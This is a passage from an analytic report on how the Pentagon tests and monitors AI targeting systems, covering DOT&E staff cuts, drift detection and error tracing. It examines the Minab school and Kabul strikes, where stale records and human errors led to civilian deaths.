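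The manual excludes generative models, so it contains little to waive for them. The Pentagon therefore has no operational test procedure designed for AI for most of the models it most wants to adopt within a month. In December 2025 the department launched GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give generative models to its three million personnel, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

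Two newer rules may narrow the gap, though neither guarantees a test with typical crews. NSPM-11 set a deadline of 3 October 2026 for standard test methods for high-security AI systems. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires cross-functional teams to assess AI, according to *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026). The board can't waive that requirement because it is set by statute.

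Testers could do useful work within 30 days if they prepared beforehand. They can keep a fixed set of recorded scenes, run the old and new models on all of them, and examine every scene where the answers differ. If the models disagree on 100 of 5,000 scenes, testers can review those in a few days. They also have to review scenes containing protected people or places even when the models agree, because both models may be wrong.

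A generative model may answer the same question differently each time. Suppose it puts a particular ambulance near the top of the target list in one run out of 20. A single run would have a 95% chance of missing this error. Testers would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and those runs would cover only one ambulance in one scene.

### Cuts and secrecy at DOT&E

Hegseth ordered the staff cuts at DOT&E on 27 May 2025. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) limits the office to 30 civilian and 15 military staff, ends its contractor support within a week, and claims savings of more than $300 million a year.

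Published accounts of the cut differ because they count different things. GAO counted 126 authorised civilian posts before the memo and 30 after it, a cut of 76%. Only 106 of the 126 were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Military Times put the earlier staff at 94 people, 82 civilian and 12 military. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* (2025) reports a smaller cut, from 94 people to 46 (51%), because it includes military staff and counts the one remaining senior executive separately from the 30 civilians. It also reports the loss of 100 to 200 contractors, possibly more people than the office employed.

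The gap between 106 and 82 civilians is harder to explain. The lower figure may leave out staff on the military departments' payrolls, whom the memo sent back. The units in the table in GAO's June 2026 report add up to 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. The table has no row for the former directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, whose posts may be some of those missing from the 89. The directorate's closure could matter for AI in particular, since emerging technologies were part of its job.

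The number of programs on the oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after four years between 237 and 266. The cuts do not explain the whole drop, because some programs had finished testing and others had merged or ended (Military Times, 2026), but DOT&E also decided that some no longer needed oversight. The number of programs per authorised civilian post, a rough measure of workload, rose from about two before the cuts to nearly six in June 2025, then fell to just under four by January 2026.

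Action officers told GAO that they had received more programs, or programs outside their expertise, and that this made undocumented shortfalls in fielded weapons more likely. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped. These officers have an interest in a larger office, but they are also best placed to know what they no longer have time to check. GAO found a higher risk but did not confirm any case of an undetected fault reaching troops, and such a case would be harder to find with fewer people looking.

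By 31 July 2026, DOT&E had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its public website, according to the letter from Warren's office, and readers now need a Defense Department access card to see them. An official told Federal News Network that adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of US weaknesses from the reports, as Military Times recounts. That concern is reasonable, because facts that are harmless separately can reveal a weakness when combined. But the reports had been public for years, so removing them does little about copies that adversaries already have, and it keeps researchers, journalists and voters from learning whether a new classifier misclassified ambulances.

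### GAO's review of ten AI projects

In GAO's October 2026 survey of ten AI projects, six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in an operational environment, according to KJZZ. A team that has found risks can act on them, and the four that reported none may have safer projects or may not have looked as hard. Four of the ten said their requirements did not align with the department's tenets for responsible AI, which come from a 2021 memo and are not binding.

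The Responsible AI Division, which should help such teams, had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. Military Times (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April, and that the working council on the subject did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Four components told GAO that closer collaboration could have eased problems they had during that break. The Pentagon agreed to address the staffing and to give the council a charter, but had done neither by 22 October.

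A survey of ten projects can't show how common these problems are. But three of the officials were unsure about monitoring after deployment, so some programs could reach an acceptance decision without a monitoring plan.

### The dispute over speed

In November 2025, Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Two months later, he argued that the dangers of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment". The reasoning is that soldiers die while a useful system waits for approval, and that a few weeks of real use expose faults that a test range would never produce.

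Delaying acceptance can also harm civilians. Suppose analysts working alone miss 30% of ambulances, while analysts using the system miss 16%. Each week of delay then leaves more ambulances unrecognised than if the system were in use. An official can know this only if the testers also had some analysts work without the system.

There is little evidence for this case. The press accounts of Hegseth's speeches contain no estimate of how many people have died because of delay. As of May 2026, the Pentagon had not justified the reorganisation of DOT&E to Congress, according to the letter from Warren's office. Use does expose faults, as it did with Patriot in 2003, but three airmen died, and there had already been warnings in earlier exercises. Users also have to recognise a fault before anyone can learn from it. If a crew mistakes an ambulance for an army truck and destroys it, the unit may record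 the strike as a success.

Supporters of independent testing have better evidence that tests rarely cause delays. The Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation of Defense Programs* (2011) describes a review of 40 programs with significant delays. Problems with the testing itself contributed to delays in seven programs, but were not a principal cause in any. In 37 programs, the tests found faults that then took time to fix. In a separate sample of 76 programs, operational testing cost about 1% of a program's total, excluding test facilities.

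DOT&E conducted that review with the developmental test office, and both had an interest in the answer. But the Pentagon's acquisition chief, who had less reason to defend testers, co-signed the memo, and a separate team he had commissioned reached a similar conclusion. The review is 15 years old and covers programs that moved slowly anyway. A three-month test adds little to the 15 years it takes to develop a fighter aircraft, but it could take up half the useful life of an AI model that its maker replaces every six months.

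Evidence that independent testing prevents deaths is weaker. The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* argues that faulty weapons will eventually waste far more than the cuts save. That is plausible, but it is a prediction. A fault that testers catch before fielding never harms anyone, so there is no count of the harm that testing has prevented.

The two sides partly agree. Former officials of the testing office accept that the process needs reform, according to *Test subject Pentagon cuts target ODOT&E*. In December 2025, GAO recommended that the Pentagon bring testers in when programs plan their acquisition, test in short rounds, and get continual feedback from users. For a classifier, this could mean that a tester asks about red crescents before the developers collect their first image, when adding them would require a few flights instead of a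 five-week delay. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly with five, and rejected one. According to the letter from Warren's office, it had addressed none of them by August 2026.

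## Monitoring a fielded system and tracing its errors

During a test, the testers know what every vehicle is because they sent it down the road. Once an official has accepted the river province's drone system and a unit starts to fly it, nobody has that information. The system labels a truck, the truck drives out of view, and the unit may never learn what it was. If the unit destroys the truck, investigators may not be able to reach the wreck for months. Monitoring has to rely on the few cases where someone learns what the vehicle was, and on indirect signs that conditions have changed.

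The Department of Defense's manual on AI testing requires testing to keep pace with changes to the model and to continue into operations and sustainment, but each program still has to work out how to do this. The numerical examples below are invented.

### What to log

To explain an error, investigators need the same records that testers keep in a live test, from the raw video to the operator's actions. They also need the sensor settings, the exact version of the model and its threshold. If a target came from a database, the log should include a copy of the record as it stood at that moment, its sources, and the date somebody last checked it. Without that copy, nobody can tell what the commander saw if a later correction overwrites the record.

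A unit can't keep all of its drone video. At 5 megabits per second, a drone flying around the clock records about 54 gigabytes a day, so 20 drones would produce more than a terabyte a day. A sensible rule is to keep every clip that led to an alert or a nomination, plus a random sample of the rest. Without the random sample, the unit would have no record of the objects that the system ignored, which may include ambulances.

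The log should also record later evidence, such as a patrol's report, a hospital's complaint or a clearer image from the next flight. It should record the source of each correction, because a patrol that saw the vehicle up close is more reliable than a second analyst who copied the first analyst's label.

### How to detect input drift

The simplest check for input drift compares the mix of conditions in the field with the mix in the test. Suppose 60% of the test images showed clear weather, 25% haze, 10% rain and 5% snow. In one week of winter flying, the shares are 30%, 20%, 10% and 40%. A common measure of the difference is

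distance = ½ × sum of the absolute differences between the shares

The difference between the test and field mixes here is ½ × (30 + 5 + 0 + 35), or 35 percentage points, which means that 35% of the field images would have to change category to match the test. The field mix also varies from week to week, so testers should measure that variation before they set a limit on the difference.

That check covers only conditions that somebody records. To find other changes, testers can train a second, smaller model to tell test images from field images. If it gets equal numbers of each and is right 51% of the time, it can barely tell them apart. If it is right 90% of the time, something has changed, and testers can look at the images it separates most easily. The cause may be a new type of roof, or only a new time stamp in the corner of the video. Testers can also track the system's outputs. If the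 share of vehicles labelled "army truck" rises from 4% to 9%, a convoy may have arrived or the classifier may have started making a new mistake.

### Why stable inputs do not prove stable accuracy

Suppose 1,000 pick-ups covered with tarpaulins pass each week, and the system labels them all "farm truck". At first, ten carry rocket launchers, so the error rate is 1%. Then a militia learns that the system ignores tarpaulins, and the number carrying launchers rises to 200. The error rate rises to 20%, although the images, labels and confidence scores look the same. Researchers call this concept drift, meaning that the correct answers change while the inputs stay the same.

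Rare classes can also change with little effect on an overall drift measure. If one vehicle in 2,000 is an ambulance and the local medical service switches to a smaller emblem, only 0.05% of the images change. Recall for ambulances could fall to zero while the drift measure barely changes. Testers could track the ambulance images separately, but if they use the system's labels to find those images, they will leave out the ambulances that the system misses.

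A drift alarm does not prove that accuracy has fallen. Snow may trigger an alarm, for example, even if the classifier is still accurate in snow. The only way to find out is to compare some of the classifier's answers with the correct ones.

### Sampled human review

Which of the system's answers people check matters more than how many they check. Suppose 100 ambulances pass, and the system labels 80 of them "ambulance" and the other 20 "army truck". If analysts check only the ambulance alerts, they will find that all 80 are correct. To find the misses, they have to look at vehicles that the system labelled as something else or did not detect.

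A random sample of those will contain few ambulances, so reviewers should check a larger share of the vehicles seen where ambulances are likely. Suppose the system labels 1,000 vehicles "army truck" in a week, and 100 of them passed near a clinic. Reviewers check all 100 and find three ambulances. They also check a random 90 of the other 900 and find one. Because they checked a tenth of that group, they count that one as about ten, which brings the week's estimate to 13 mislabeled ambulances. This estimate is very rough, because finding one ambulance in the sample would be unsurprising if the 900 vehicles included anywhere from one to about 50.

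Reviewers, like the people who label test data, should work without seeing the system's answer and with better information than the system had. If medical services share records of their journeys afterwards, analysts can find those ambulances in the recorded video and count how many the system recognised. This measures recall directly, because it starts from real ambulances instead of the system's answers. Some medical services will refuse, with good reason, to tell an army about their movements.

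### How long a monitoring alarm takes

The list for the river province expects two armoured ambulances with a small red cross each week. Suppose the unit manages to verify every one, and sounds an alarm if the system misses at least four out of 20. If the encounters are independent and the true miss rate is p, the chance of an alarm is

P(alarm) = 1 − [the chances of 0, 1, 2 and 3 misses added together]

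where the chance of exactly k misses is C(20, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ, and C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k encounters from 20. The table also gives the results for more sensitive alarms.

| Misses that sound the alarm | True miss rate 5% | True miss rate 15% | True miss rate 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 1.6% | 35% | 89% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 60% | 96% |
| 2 or more | 26% | 82% | 99% |

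If the testers accepted a miss rate of 5%, an alarm set at four misses will rarely go off without cause and will usually detect a rise to 30%. But it will probably not detect a tripling to 15%. An alarm set at two misses would usually detect that rise, but it would also go off in about a quarter of the periods when nothing is wrong.

At two encounters a week, 20 encounters take ten weeks, and a system that misses 30% will have missed about six ambulances in that time. The unit can act as soon as it counts the fourth miss, but that comes after about 13 encounters on average, or nearly seven weeks. If the unit can verify only one encounter in four, it needs 40 weeks to collect 20 verified encounters. Running many alarms also makes it more likely that one will go off by chance. If the unit sets a separate alarm at four misses for each of eight symbols in each of five regions, and the miss rate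 is 5% everywhere, there is a 47% chance that at least one of the 40 alarms goes off over 20 encounters each.

For rare classes, counting misses is too slow to be the only safeguard. A single ambulance nominated as a target should be enough to start an investigation.

### Triggers for retesting and return to an earlier version

Some triggers for retesting don't depend on knowing whether the system classified objects correctly. A program can require new tests when developers change the model or its threshold, when the drone gets a new camera or flies higher, when the unit moves to an untested district, or when the first snow falls. A near miss reported by an aid organisation should also trigger a test. For each trigger, the plan should name the test required and say how the unit may use the system until it is done. Otherwise the unit may keep using the system as before while testers wait for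 an available aircraft.

If a new version causes errors, the unit can roll back to the old one. This works only if the program has kept the old model, its threshold, its image-processing code and software that can still run it. Crews should practise rolling back before they need to, and should know which version they have afterwards, since the two may make different mistakes.

Rollback doesn't help when the world has changed rather than the software. If snow has hidden the emblems, the old version will probably miss them too. The better response is to restrict the system's use, for example by stopping nominations of trucks until testers have results for snow.

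### Updates that help the average and harm a rare class

Suppose developers add thousands of pictures of army trucks to the training data, including some of trucks built on the same chassis as the local ambulances. They then compare the old and new versions of the model on 10,000 images.

| Version | Ambulances right | Other vehicles right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 95 of 100 | 9,405 of 9,900 | 95.0% |
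| New | 60 of 100 | 9,702 of 9,900 | 97.6% |

The update removes 297 errors on other vehicles and adds 35 on ambulances, so a program that installs any version with a better overall score would install it.

Testers can often detect such harm with fewer images by comparing the two versions' answers image by image, as they can also do with new language models. Suppose there are 60 independent ambulance images, and the old version is right and the new one wrong on six of them, while the reverse never happens. If the versions were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one, and the chance of all six favouring the old version would be (½)⁶, or 1.6%. Testers can also run the new version in the background on live video for two weeks while crews see only the old version's labels, and analysts can then review the disagreements.

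Field data can make an update worse. If crews accept the label "army truck" for an ambulance and the image goes into the next training set with that label, the new version will learn the mistake. Developers should therefore keep unverified labels apart from verified ones.

### A procedure for tracing an error

When a strike may have hit the wrong object, investigators should first copy the logs and the installed software, before an update replaces them. They should then identify the object using sources outside the targeting process, and trace the information from its origin to the order to fire. In staged tests, the trace ran from the sensor to the operator, but in a real strike it may start with an old database record, and it ends with a commander's decision.

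| Stage | Question | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Source data | Was the record of the site correct on the day? | Search every system with information on the site, including any with no link to the target database |
| Sensor | Did anyone have a recent image, and could an expert recognise the object in it? | Show the image to an expert who doesn't know the outcome |
| Model | Did software classify, rank or recommend the target, and from what input? | Rerun the same version with the original record, then with a corrected one |
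| Display | Did the screen show the record's age and any conflicting information? | Recreate the screen from the logs |
| Crew | Whose job was it to check, and did they think the software had done it? | Interview people separately, and give the same case to other crews |
| Command decision | What did the commander know, and which checks did the commander require or skip? | Compare the order, the legal advice and the time available |

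Investigators should go through all six stages even if they find a fault in the first, because someone may have had a chance to catch it at a later stage. They should also look for the same fault elsewhere. If one record was seven years out of date, others from the same office are probably out of date too.

### The Minab school strike: what went wrong with the records

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The building stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). According to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Military Times, the building had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall separated the two sometime between 2013 and 2016.

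The US target database still listed the building as an IRGC facility. An analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. The note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but no one updated the database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

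NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which reports on a Bloomberg investigation, describes the same unseen note. Both accounts rest on unnamed sources, who may overlap. The changes at the site are better established because commercial satellite images show them. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings.

The New York Times reported that targeting officials used imagery that was seven years old and did not show the school, but images from about 2019 should have shown the walls and the playground. Either the imagery was older than reported, or it was too poor to show these features, or someone failed to recognise them. Investigators would need the image itself to tell whether the sensor or a person was at fault.

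The source data may have contained a second error. A UN fact-finding mission found that the United States had relied on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. If so, correcting the building's record might not have stopped the strike, though commanders would have known that they were about to attack a school.

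### What is reported about AI at Minab

No public evidence shows that an image classifier mistook the school for a military building. According to Gizmodo, unnamed officials told The New York Times in March that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former officers and people familiar with the campaign blamed the analysts who compile target lists years in advance. Maven's low published accuracy on images therefore doesn't explain the strike.

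Later reports describe a larger role for software, though not as a classifier. According to NDTV, the site was entered into the Maven Smart System with its old classification, and the system included it among the recommended targets for the first day. A high ranking would have been reasonable for a site recorded as an IRGC naval facility. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why they expected this. If the lack of a warning reassured them, that was automation bias, even though the software made no classification error.

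Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in intelligence, and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. It has since reportedly changed the software to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. That would be a useful safeguard, but testers would have to measure how many stale records the software finds and whether crews do less checking of their own as a result.

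Albergotti writes that reviewers look at each target again in the last day or two before a strike, and if something seems odd, they normally ask for computer vision software to compare old and new images. Nobody has said publicly whether they did so here. A reviewer who sees only old information has little reason to ask for the comparison. Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since it can search far more information than people can. That may be true of a system designed for the purpose, but nobody has published a test of one.

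The number of targets left people less time to catch the error. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely worked as programmed, but that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. If, hypothetically, 0.5% of the 13,000 target records were wrong in this way, forces would have attacked 65 wrong sites.

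Staff cuts removed another chance to catch the error. Central Command's team for limiting civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no specialist in civilian harm reviewed the Minab site, officials told Bloomberg. The rules did not require such a review. It is unclear whether anyone carried out target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence.

The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. Central Command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, has said that people make the final decisions on what to attack. On current evidence, the first known fault was in the source data. It may have passed through the model stage, and people at the crew and command stages failed to catch it. Almost nothing is public about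 the display, including whether it showed the record's age.

### Death tolls and official findings

The published death tolls for Minab differ. Iranian state media reported 168 dead, and in March the chair of the UN mission put the toll at more than 168 (UN News, 2026). Drop Site News, whose reporters spoke to teachers, parents and first responders, counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

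The UN mission seems to have lowered its figure. Its September report attributed at least 178 civilian deaths to two US strikes, including 22 at a sports complex in Lamerd, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. That leaves at least 156 for Minab, the same as Drop Site's count. But Reuters describes the 22 people in Lamerd as killed or injured, so the Minab toll could be higher.

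The Pentagon has not published its findings. NPR confirmed that a preliminary internal inquiry found the United States responsible for the strike. People briefed on the inquiry told CNN that Central Command had produced the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information. The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had struck a school.

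By October, officials said the full investigation had been nearly complete for several months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg story, reports that investigators found that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike. It also says senior officials intended to withhold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, although a Pentagon spokesperson said the inquiry was still under way. The report had apparently not appeared by late November. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would force its release.

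The UN mission published its own findings on 17 September. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime, and that the United States had acted recklessly by attacking despite a substantial risk that the building was civilian. The US State Department rejected the report, which is not legally binding. The report's most useful finding for tracing the error is that the school was the intended point of impact. If that is right, the fault lay in the choice of target rather than in the missile's guidance.

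### A test that could have exposed the Minab failure

A better test of Maven's image classifier would probably not have prevented the strike. Even a classifier that recognises every school in the test data is useless if nobody runs it on a current picture of the building. The test has to cover the whole process, from the database to the approved target list.

Testers could take a copy of the target database and add 60 records of sites that used to be military but are now schools or clinics. The change would show only in a recent satellite image for 20 of the sites, in a note in a separate analyst's tool for another 20, and on a public website or map for the last 20. Testers would mix these records with 940 valid targets and have the usual staff process all 1,000 in 24 hours with the usual software. They would then count how many of the 60 remained on the list and record the stage at which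 staff removed each of the others. Repeating the exercise with other staff and a week to do the work would show how much the time pressure mattered.

A much cheaper test, which needs no crew, is to enter a correction in the analyst's tool and time how long it takes to reach the target record. If the reports about Minab are right, the 2019 note had not reached the record after more than six years, so the system would have failed this test in any year since.

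The Department of Defense's manual gives some basis for such tests, because it requires the independent test set to allow for erroneous inputs, and an outdated target record is an erroneous input. But a different agency maintains the database, so testers who define "the system" as Maven alone may treat the database as that agency's responsibility. The test plan should therefore cover every source that can put a target on the list. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps could flag doubtful sites for people to review. Testers could run this comparison on the same 60 records to see how many doubtful sites it finds.

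### The Kabul strike of August 2021

A US drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 killed an aid worker and nine other civilians, seven of them children. People watching the drone video had mistaken the water containers in his car for explosives. According to Just Security, the Pentagon's inspector general cited confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. The investigation report is classified.

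The sensor could show the containers but not what was in them, and people misinterpreted the video. Software may have flagged the car, as Just Security suspects, but no public evidence shows that an AI classifier was at fault. The logs would settle this if they record whether an alert came before the analysts first became suspicious. Testers could also measure the bias by telling half the crews to expect a car bomb, then showing all of them the same video of a family loading water.

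Outsiders rarely learn whether AI was used in a particular strike. According to Airwars, which tracks civilian harm, the US military first publicly acknowledged using AI in individual strikes in February 2024, when a Central Command official said that Maven's algorithms had helped identify targets in Iraq and Syria. Just Security proposes that Congress require the Pentagon to disclose which targeting algorithms were involved whenever civilians are harmed, even if the software only supported a human decision. To comply, units would have to keep the logs that investigators already need.
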